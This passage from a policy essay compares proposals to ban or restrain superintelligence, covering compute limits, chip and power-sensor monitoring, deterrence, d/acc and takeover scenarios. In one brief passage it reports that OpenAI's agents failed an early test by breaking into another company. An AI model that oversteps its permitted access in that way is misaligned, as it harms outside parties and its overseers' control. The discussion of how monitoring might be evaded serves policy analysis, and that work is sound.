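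The ban can be lifted gradually only if the treaty is still working. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and a ban that collapses would be much more dangerous than one that is ended deliberately. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, each country would restart with whatever chips it had, and raising limits slowly would be too risky for any of them.

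Scher and colleagues considered dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. They think a country that broke the ban might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against dismantling because people would lose the safe uses of existing AI. Their proposal relies instead on inspectors noticing a violation and governments being willing to act before the first large training run is finished.

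## Why the definitions differ

The proposals count different things as violations. Inspectors would look for training runs above 10²⁴ operations under MIRI's agreement, and for agents that choose their own research methods under ControlAI's bill. A government practising MAIM would watch for a rival about to pull far ahead. The definitions differ mainly because the drafters fear different outcomes, can get different evidence, need to act at different times and depend on different people's support.

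### The outcome they fear

MIRI's agreement and MAIM are motivated by different fears. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond people in cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition doesn't depend on who owns the AI, because an AI that kills everyone is equally bad whether it runs in an American or a Chinese datacenter.

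Hendrycks and Khoja also fear a loss of control, but much of their argument concerns a state that keeps control of its superintelligence. They write that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Nobody could recognise such a bid by examining the machine alone, because the same machine would threaten other states less if they had equally good ones.

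Proof that a superintelligence always obeyed its owner would ease fears of losing control of it, but would make rival states more afraid of what the owner might do with it. A ban on all superintelligence covers both dangers, but it also forbids machines that pose only one of them.

### The evidence they can get

A treaty between governments that distrust each other has to rely on things a foreign inspector can check. A Chinese inspector in Texas could count chips and measure electricity use, but would have trouble finding out what a company's managers intended.

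A British court could find out much more about what a developer knew and intended. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a company to preserve its records, and inspectors could demand explanations. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would have to consider whether the developer ignored warnings or test results, so emails in which engineers worried about a test would be useful evidence. The draft can therefore define offences by intent and recklessness, while MIRI's agreement presumes a bad intention from the size of an unauthorised training run.

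Arms-control treaties have long had gaps for activities that inspectors couldn't detect. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Those tests were still useful for developing weapons. MIRI's agreement has a similar gap for small clusters of chips.

### When the rule has to act

MIRI's limits apply before training, whereas the tests in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, need a model to examine. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, argues for acting early because a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is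 gone.

Under the American bill, a new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the British bill, courts would normally order its destruction. Even if officials destroyed every copy they knew about, the Chinese government would have no way to confirm that none remained.

Barnett wants governments to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous system. He includes systems that could help build a dangerous successor, even if only after modification. But officials would have to predict all this before the model exists.

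ControlAI's ban on automated research applies at a stage of development between MIRI's limits and the tests in S. 2938. At that stage the dangerous model doesn't exist yet, but the agents doing the research do, and a court can examine their logs and the company's plans. The court still couldn't tell from those records whether the research would lead to superintelligence.

### Whose support they need

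The open letter of October 2025 needed only signatures. People who would not agree on a limit to the number of computing operations could still support a ban that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus". MIRI's proposed agreement needs the consent of the United States and China, which would want to know exactly what they were giving up. A numerical limit helps because it is the same for both countries, and neither has to trust the other's opinion about which models are dangerous.

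MIRI's drafters also made concessions to attract members. Countries that join could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse countries that don't. Military and intelligence datacenters could have less intrusive inspections, although Scher and colleagues recognise that this might hurt the agreement. Barnett expects restraint to become less popular as more people and businesses depend on AI. MIRI's rule stops new training but leaves existing services running, so it should meet less resistance.

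Neither the U.S. nor China has accepted such a limit. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue could be a first step, but agreeing to hold it doesn't restrict anyone's training runs.

MAIM needs much less agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its minimal forms require no new treaty, so a state can choose its own red line and leave it partly vague. Treaty negotiators could hardly leave a red line vague, since each side would suspect the other of planning to exploit it.

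### Easy tests and accurate tests

A definition based on an easily checked proxy bans some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. A definition that describes the danger more directly makes fewer of these mistakes, but officials may be unable to apply it in time.

English traffic law has the same problem. It forbids dangerous driving, which a court usually judges afterwards, and sets a blood alcohol limit, which police can enforce before anyone crashes. But some drivers just over the limit would have got home safely, and the limit doesn't stop exhausted drivers who have drunk nothing.

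A limit on training compute resembles the alcohol limit for drivers in that both use a measurable quantity to stand in for risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that regulators can measure compute reliably, though it may be a poor guide to risk. Statistics on how people use a model could be a much better guide, but they may be hard to collect and are available only after release.

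A lower compute limit catches more dangerous work but also more harmless work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the operations in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is less than 10²², so MIRI's agreement would not require supervision even if the fine-tuning gave the model a dangerous skill. Lowering the supervision threshold to 10²¹ would catch more of this work. But sixteen H100s can do 10²¹ operations in less than a day, so inspectors would also have to review many harmless university experiments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a limit below the frontier the most cautious choice, but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens.

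Limits may also go out of date faster than MIRI assumed. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the top of that range, a fixed limit would allow ten times as much effective training after about seven months.

Another weakness of compute thresholds is that a model can do better by running for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, and found that none attached any duty to running a model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord suggests that regulators could keep a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, for most models and set a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models with further training that lets them benefit from long running times. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but inspectors would have to find out what kind of training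 a model had received, which is harder than adding up operations.

### What inspectors can check today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

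The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A state determined to cheat could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Even then, the paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so it is less useful against a small hidden laboratory.

Power sensors have done well in early studies. Training on many chips alternates between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and this rhythm affects how much electricity the datacenter draws. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them, with a 1% false alarm rate. Each observation lasted five minutes, so that rate means about three false alarms a day.

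Watching for longer improves detection. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs even under the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But they had no measurements from a real datacenter, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

In a later experiment on a real chip, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A program learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

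That is impressive for one chip running a small model, but one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If each of the 10,000 chips in a datacenter produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour, so they would need a way to combine the readings. The method can also fail without warning if the recordings of permitted work are faulty, and Kimpson didn't test it against an operator who adapted to the detector.

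Stronger controls built into the chips will take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for controls that could withstand a competent state, and they saw little progress in the year after the estimate. In August 2026 Barnett wrote that monitoring technology still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

Both power studies are about detecting whether chips are training a model. Neither can show what the model will be able to do, or whether a person approved an agent's plans. Even with perfect sensors, a compute limit would therefore be much easier to enforce than a definition based on capability or autonomy. Baker and colleagues add that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule achieves its purpose.

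### Why drafters combine them

Most of the detailed proposals combine a core definition with proxies. Article I of MIRI's agreement forbids members to develop superintelligence "by any means", so a laboratory that built one with very little computing power would still break the treaty. The agreement's compute limits let inspectors step in much earlier, before anyone knows whether a project is dangerous. ControlAI also adds precursors to its definition, and Aguirre adds a cap on operations to his three properties.

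The core definition also gives officials a reason to change a proxy that has stopped working. If algorithms improve, they can lower the limit without renegotiating the purpose of the treaty. They can also make exceptions. Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body could authorise an unusually large training run for self-driving cars, because the purpose is to prevent superintelligence and better self-driving cars don't bring it much closer.

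*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be high-risk. Regulators could then examine those models more closely. A model that falls below the threshold could still be illegal under the core definition, but regulators might have no reason to examine it.

### Six cases

The definitions differ most clearly when we apply them to the same systems. In the table below, the compute definition is MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The capability definition forbids AI that exceeds people in most domains. The autonomy definition forbids general-purpose AI that carries out long tasks without human approval, and the self-improvement definition forbids AI that chooses the methods of AI research without human approval. The last two columns give the technical and political meanings of "uncontrolled".

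| Case | Compute | Capability | Autonomy | Self-improvement | Technically uncontrolled? | Politically uncontrolled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prover superhuman only in mathematics | Depends on the size of its training run | Allows: only one field | Allows: too narrow | Allows: does no AI research | No: people can switch it off | Depends on whether outsiders can inspect it |
| A very large model that takes no actions | Forbids: run exceeds the limit | Forbids if it beats people in most fields | Allows: only answers questions | Allows: people direct the research | No, while it stays passive | Less likely: large datacenters are hard to hide |
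| A small distilled model that automates AI research | Allows: small training run | Allows: expert in too few fields | Forbids if it can do other work too | Forbids: directs AI research | Perhaps not, but its successors might be | Likely: runs on a few chips |
| A large group of cooperating agents | Allows: no new training | Depends on whether they count as one system | Forbids: they act without approval | Allows, unless they do AI research | Perhaps: people must find every copy | Depends on who can read their messages |
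| An obedient superintelligence owned by one state | Probably forbids: large training run | Forbids: beats people in most fields | Depends on whether it waits for orders | Depends on how people built it | No: it obeys its owner | Yes, if rivals can't inspect or stop it |
| Many human-level AIs that gradually replace human decision-makers | Depends on each training run | Allows: they only equal people | Depends on whether human approval is real | Allows: they do other work | Not individually, but perhaps together | No: it happens in the open |

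A compute limit forbids the very large passive model, which does nothing by itself, and allows the small research model, which might start an intelligence recursion. The rules on autonomy and self-improvement do nearly the opposite. The small model stays below the compute limit because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, distillation separates a model's abilities from the original training run.

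A compute limit could still have prevented the small model indirectly, by making it illegal to train the larger model that taught it. This works only if the limit takes effect before anyone trains a suitable teacher. Once the small model exists, it can run on hardware that nobody monitors. It would still need a large cluster to train a much bigger successor, so inspectors might catch that attempt. They might not if the model found ways to train a successor with much less computing power. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would also become far less effective once AI could do the research.

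Whether to forbid the passive model depends on how long it is likely to stay passive. The compute limit is right to ban it if customers can turn it into an agent in an afternoon, but if its owner can reliably prevent that, the limit bans a useful scientific tool for little gain in safety.

Whether the ban applies to the cooperating agents depends on whether the law counts them together. To account for this, ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to report every year on abilities that might become dangerous in combination. But an annual report would be slow protection against agents that can organise an attack in days. The two meanings of "uncontrolled" clearly give opposite answers only for the obedient superintelligence.

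### Replacing human decision-makers

Human-level AIs are the hardest case for any ban on superintelligence. Suppose a bank lets AI approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Later the AI approves all loans, and the bank stops training loan officers. Other companies do the same to keep costs down, and government departments follow. After twenty years, AI makes most of the country's important decisions, though no single system is cleverer than a capable person and any of them could be switched off.

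Switching off all the AI systems might be impossible in practice, because few people would still know how to do the systems' work. Barnett similarly expects that restraining AI development will require greater sacrifices as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life. People could lose control in this way even if no one builds a machine that resists them.

A definition that covers AI able to "match or exceed" people, like the one in Sanders and Casar's first summary, would forbid such AI even when it only advised people. That would give up a lot if the real problem is the loss of human authority. A rule on autonomy comes closer to the problem, but officials could satisfy it by approving thousands of decisions a day without reading them.

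Governments could instead reserve certain decisions for people, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do for military ones. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicts that fatal AI mistakes will recur until a catastrophic one makes everyone reconsider. Gradually replacing people with AI in banks and ministries might never produce such a mistake. If the AI usually made better decisions than the people it replaced, each further step would look reasonable.

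People have long relied on machines and specialists without losing the ability to change course. Voters could insist on keeping human officials in charge, and a slow process leaves time to notice what is happening. But the officials who enforce a ban on superintelligence could be among those replaced by AI. If inspectors came to depend on AI to decide which datacenters to search, the ban might stop working even though nobody had broken it.

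## Whether every proposal contains the ban

Drafters who define superintelligence differently could still agree that somebody must stop people from building an uncontrolled one. One argument implies that they have to agree, because no plan for a stable world could last without such a ban:

1. A superintelligence that nobody controls could undo any settlement people had reached.
2. People could not rely on any defence they had prepared against it.
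3. More than one actor could build it.
4. A lasting order must therefore stop anyone from building it.

"Controls" has its technical meaning here, so the machine is one that nobody, including its makers, can correct. If the three premises are true, they are as much of a problem for a balance of threats or a network of defences as for a treaty. But serious critics dispute each premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion.

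### Whether such a machine could exist

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is a system's power to change its surroundings rather than its intelligence. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be another such tool. They think an AI working alone will do no better in most real tasks than people with AI's help.

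Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation, and a grandmaster can add almost nothing to a good program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few exceptions outside games. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to tests in which a chatbot persuades people to give money to charity, since people often do that willingly.

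They also expect ordinary caution to expose a dangerous AI early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. An AI that behaved well only during tests would be harder to catch, but they regard this as an engineering problem that better AI would help solve.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the objection about control. OpenAI's agents did fail an early test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they failed it by breaking into another company. An early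 failure is reassuring only if it does little harm. This one did limited harm, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

A bigger gap in the essay is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and expects governments to exempt them from any safety rules. The gradual, market-driven caution the essay describes might not restrain an army that feared losing a war.

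Narayanan and Kapoor have since said what would change their minds. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with three *AI 2027* authors and others, they agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. Such a system could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes is beginning to happen. They therefore disagree with supporters of a ban mostly about whether such a machine is coming soon, and say much less about whether a settlement could survive it.

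### Resilience instead of restriction

Because Narayanan and Kapoor think uncontrolled superintelligence is unlikely, they want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and tighter screening of orders for synthetic biology. They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If thousands of products relied on a few permitted models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread among computers running Windows. If someone leaked a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would be unprepared.

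They generally favour publishing powerful models openly, but they acknowledge that doing so might release a superintelligence and that nonproliferation "might help to contain" one. They advise policymakers to encourage openness cautiously and to be ready to change course. This is sensible if the danger would become visible in time, but developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

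Part of their case also doesn't apply to a ban that covers everyone. A law that let only five companies build superintelligence would give them a great deal of power over the rest of the economy, an advantage no company would gain under a complete ban.

A better objection is that the ban would be hard to enforce. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. MIRI's drafters would answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck, at least for training. That answer gets weaker each time researchers find a way to train the same model with fewer chips.

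Kapoor and Narayanan also list three features that make a government's action "extraordinary" and so harder to justify. The action responds to harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making policy. A ban on superintelligence clearly has the first feature. On the second, they are writing mainly about misuse, where a criminal does the harm and the company only made the tool, but a company that lost control of its own AI would be directly responsible. And a ban that Congress passed by an ordinary vote would not bypass the normal process.

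### Buterin's defences

Buterin accepts that superintelligence could end in "irreversible human disempowerment", but he wants people to prepare defences to make this less likely. He calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". People would favour technologies that help defenders and avoid handing more power to a central authority.

*d/acc* (2025) describes an imaginary outbreak in which a new virus reaches a city in 2042. Pocket testers can detect the virus in a single breath the day after scientists sequence it. Filters already clean most indoor air, and hospitals can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected. That is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak ends within two months without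 a lockdown order.

He applies the same reasoning to AI by considering how it might take over. It could hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Better software security would help against hacking, clean air and fast vaccines would help against a plague, and tools for checking claims would help against persuasion. All of these defenses would be useful even if no AI ever attacked anyone.

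AI safety researchers objected to Buterin's earlier essay, arguing that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, before these defences are ready. He found this the most convincing criticism and answered it with two kinds of regulation. He would begin with legal liability for the people who use, supply or develop AI. He also suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security.

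If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years. Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that shut it down unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not quietly exempt an army or a favoured company. Laptops and phones would not be affected.

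This is much less than a ban on superintelligence. Anyone could train anything until the three bodies withheld a signature, which they would do only after warning signs that an AI was about to cause catastrophic damage. The cut would also be indiscriminate, stopping the chips running a hospital's software along with those running the dangerous system.

A weekly signature may also be too slow. If the bodies decided on a pause the day after signing, the chips could keep working for another six days, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, since any one body could impose it. It also means a government with enough influence over one of them could threaten to shut down the world's datacenters.

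Buterin calls liability and the cut "temporary stopgaps", because he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer did about five years earlier. Better algorithms would also weaken the cut. If they improved threefold a year, as MIRI's drafters assume, they would offset a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four, though progress would probably be slower with so few chips available for experiments. The cut is only meant to give people time to finish the defences.

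### Whether defences would hold

Defenders might not build their defenses in time, or might not keep building them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that d/acc works only if its followers keep building defensive technology and approving of others who do, perhaps for centuries after all its current supporters have died. Religions and markets have lasted that long, but people's incentives usually shape their culture, and offensive technology can be very profitable.

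A defence that is itself an AI also faces a legal difficulty. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that a defensive AI that obeys its operators would have to stay within the law, because its operators are liable for what it does. If it detected a rogue AI running in a foreign datacenter, it might be able to disable the datacenter but be forbidden to, because breaking into someone else's computers is a crime. Governments could authorise such action in advance, as they authorise police to enter a house, but this would give someone the power to stop a rogue AI, which is part of what a ban is for.

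The need for a ban depends on how well defence works. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* makes this point about pivotal acts, arguing that striking first is necessary only if nobody can realistically defend against the attack. The balance between attack and defence could vary by field. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws favour defenders, who can examine their own systems more closely than attackers can. But a superintelligence could choose where to attack, and good software security would be little help if it released a biological virus. Defences would need to be adequate in every field at once, including against methods that no person had thought of.

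That is a strong reason to doubt that defences would be enough by themselves, but they could still be useful. They might defeat a weaker AI that escaped first, and the resulting alarm could make governments willing to act before a stronger one appeared.

### Making cooperation pay

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, is more concerned with the human rivals who might race to build a superintelligence. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he considers what people would do if they suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argues that fighting over them would look foolish, because cooperation would be a safer way to become better off. In his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he adds that this holds even though dividing the resources would still be zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

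Suppose two states have equal resources, and every doubling of its resources is worth the same to a state. If the total can't grow, a state that seizes everything doubles its resources. If a state that loses a war keeps half of what it had, it loses as much value as it would have gained by seizing everything, so a state can expect to gain from fighting whenever it is more likely to win than to lose.

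If technology multiplied the total by a thousand, each state would gain almost ten doublings by sharing and almost eleven by seizing everything. If a loser would keep half of what it has today, fighting is the better choice only when the chance of losing is below about 8%.

The example leaves out the fear behind MAIM, that a rival will become dominant. A state with that fear may care more about the balance of power than about its own wealth, and making both sides a thousand times richer wouldn't change that balance. Drexler's reasoning would also do little to restrain an uncontrolled superintelligence, which might put its chance of losing far below 8% and might want all the resources it could get.

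Drexler's argument is therefore more useful as a way to make a ban acceptable than as a substitute for one. Governments that expect to share the gains have less reason to build superintelligence secretly or to suspect each other of doing so.

### Whether a second builder matters

If only one company or state could ever build a superintelligence, people would need to restrain only that one. This could happen if the leader moved so far ahead that nobody else finished building one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin says that whether this happens depends on how AI improves. With exponential growth, everyone improves by the same percentage each year, so a developer who is 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. If the growth rate rises over time, the lead widens.

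If each developer's growth rate is proportional to how good its AI already is, a 20% lead grows to 50% by the time the follower's AI is twice as good as it was at the start. By the time the follower's AI is five times as good as it was at the start, the leader's is six times as good as the follower's. In what Buterin calls the worst case, the leader makes one sudden discovery, uses it to make all the others and takes over.

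A lead like this doesn't remove the need to stop people. Several developers would have been in the race before one pulled ahead, and nobody could have known in advance which one to restrain. A winner that kept control of its AI could stop everyone else by force, as in a pivotal act, but if it lost control, the disaster would already have happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor also provide good evidence that more than one actor could build advanced AI, though they use it to argue against restrictions. They write that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and that a state could easily afford training. As this knowledge spreads, a ban becomes more necessary and harder to enforce.

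### Preventing something without forbidding it

The three premises, if true, show that a settlement will last only if nobody builds an uncontrolled superintelligence. It doesn't follow that a plan must prohibit anything, because people often prevent disasters without forbidding the activity that causes them. For example, people could still light stoves after cities stopped burning down, which happened mainly because of brick walls, water mains and fire brigades.

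Some plans for AI would slow the development of superintelligence but still aim to reach it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one from July 2026 that recommends an international deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep moving slowly and safely towards superintelligence, taking perhaps a decade instead of a year. Someone would still have to restrain any company that went too fast.

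Buterin doesn't want to rule out superintelligence permanently either. He proposes building AI as a tool for now and later connecting it more closely to the human brain, until superintelligence becomes a combination of people and machines. Like the slowdown, his proposal allows superintelligence as long as people don't lose control of it.

The reply is that a fire brigade learns from one fire how to fight the next, but people might not survive their first uncontrolled superintelligence, so someone has to step in before it exists. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Buterin's three bodies would need a warning before they withheld their signatures. His approach gives up much less of AI's benefits than a ban would if warnings come early and are easy to recognise,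 but only a rule already in force could help if the first clear warning is the catastrophe itself.

This reply supports stopping dangerous projects early, but it leaves open how. Governments could do so by limiting chips, licensing each training run or slowing everyone down. A formal prohibition has some advantages over these methods, because companies would know in advance what they may not do and inspectors would have a legal reason to investigate before anything has gone wrong.

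It also matters who stops the development of uncontrolled superintelligence. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch warns that a team preparing to shut down every rival would feel pressure to act before its rivals could defend themselves or shut it down. An institution that many countries supervised would be under less pressure to hurry, which is another reason for the shared process he prefers in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

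### Three meanings of "shared"

Whether the five families of proposals share a ban depends on what "share" means. They might all forbid building uncontrolled superintelligence. They might all keep a power to stop it, with or without a rule against it. Or they might only count it as a failure of the plan if someone builds it.

| Family | Forbids building it | Keeps a power to stop it | Counts it as failure |
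|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal acts | No: one actor prevents it without making a rule | Yes, in versions that stop rivals | Yes |
| Treaties and national laws | Yes | Yes, but national laws end at the border | Yes |
| Deterrence | No: states threaten rivals' projects | Yes, by sabotage | Yes |
| Existential security | Not explicitly | Probably, but Ord leaves the means open | Yes |
| Defensive technology | No | Only if liability proves too weak | Yes |

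Only treaties and national laws clearly forbid uncontrolled superintelligence. A threat under MAIM can look like a prohibition to the threatened state, but it applies to one state's bid for dominance and might not apply to a joint project whose members had all agreed to go ahead. Buterin admits that his first essay offered only "vague appeals to not build risky forms of superintelligence", which bind nobody.

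The power to stop uncontrolled superintelligence is much more common than a ban on it. MIRI's treaty provides for inspectors, sanctions and, as a last resort, force, while MAIM relies on sabotage. A pivotal act in which an AGI prevents all hostile superintelligences consists almost entirely of this power, but one that only makes people more intelligent doesn't include it. Buterin's chips would provide it, though nobody has made them a requirement and he supports the idea only conditionally. Ord's existential security requires existential risk to stay low, which is hard to imagine if nobody can stop a reckless developer, but *The Precipice* doesn't say who would have that power.

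All five families of proposals count uncontrolled superintelligence as a failure. Arbital compares it to a black ace that kills everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a loss of control as a threat to every state, and Ord ranks unaligned AI as the largest existential risk of the century. Buterin intends his whole programme to avoid doom or disempowerment.

People outside the five families agree too. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two things humanity needs to benefit from AI. One is a way of living alongside AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and the other is a global security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough to build that way of living. An AI that nobody could correct would ruin both, though neither is itself a ban. In a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rapid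 improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and that AI must not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons or government decisions.

The proposals broadly agree in opposing uncontrolled superintelligence, but this agreement requires little of those who share it. Amodei shares it but opposes a ban, and a company could share it while training the largest model it can afford. The agreement also covers only machines that nobody can correct, since the families of proposals disagree about an obedient superintelligence owned by one government.

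If a ban means a rule against building uncontrolled superintelligence, not every proposal contains one. Nearly all contain a ban in the looser sense of a power to stop people, though existential security and defensive technology don't fully commit to such a power. Every proposal reflects a fear of uncontrolled superintelligence, but people who share that fear can still disagree completely about what to forbid.

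### Where governments stand

Governments have mostly voiced the shared fear without proposing a ban. As the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. Aguirre reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned the same day that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre welcomed the calls for restraint but wanted laws that governments would enforce, including one to halt recursive self-improvement.

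A week later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could discover that a company had lost control of a system, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored the auditor would not break any law.

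Neither the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September nor Trump and Xi's reported agreement on military decisions limits what either country may build. VOA reports that at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". He uses the word for AI in general, so these remarks are weak evidence of whether he would accept a limit on the kind that the bills would ban.

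The November elections have changed Congress more than the administration. After the vote, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on the Senate results, *The pro-human movement is winning*, although voters had many other issues to consider. Later that month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared Wang's essay about losing control of superintelligence and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that "it can't wait until 2027". But her party doesn't take over until January 2027. If Trump then vetoed a ban, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so its supporters would need Republican votes.
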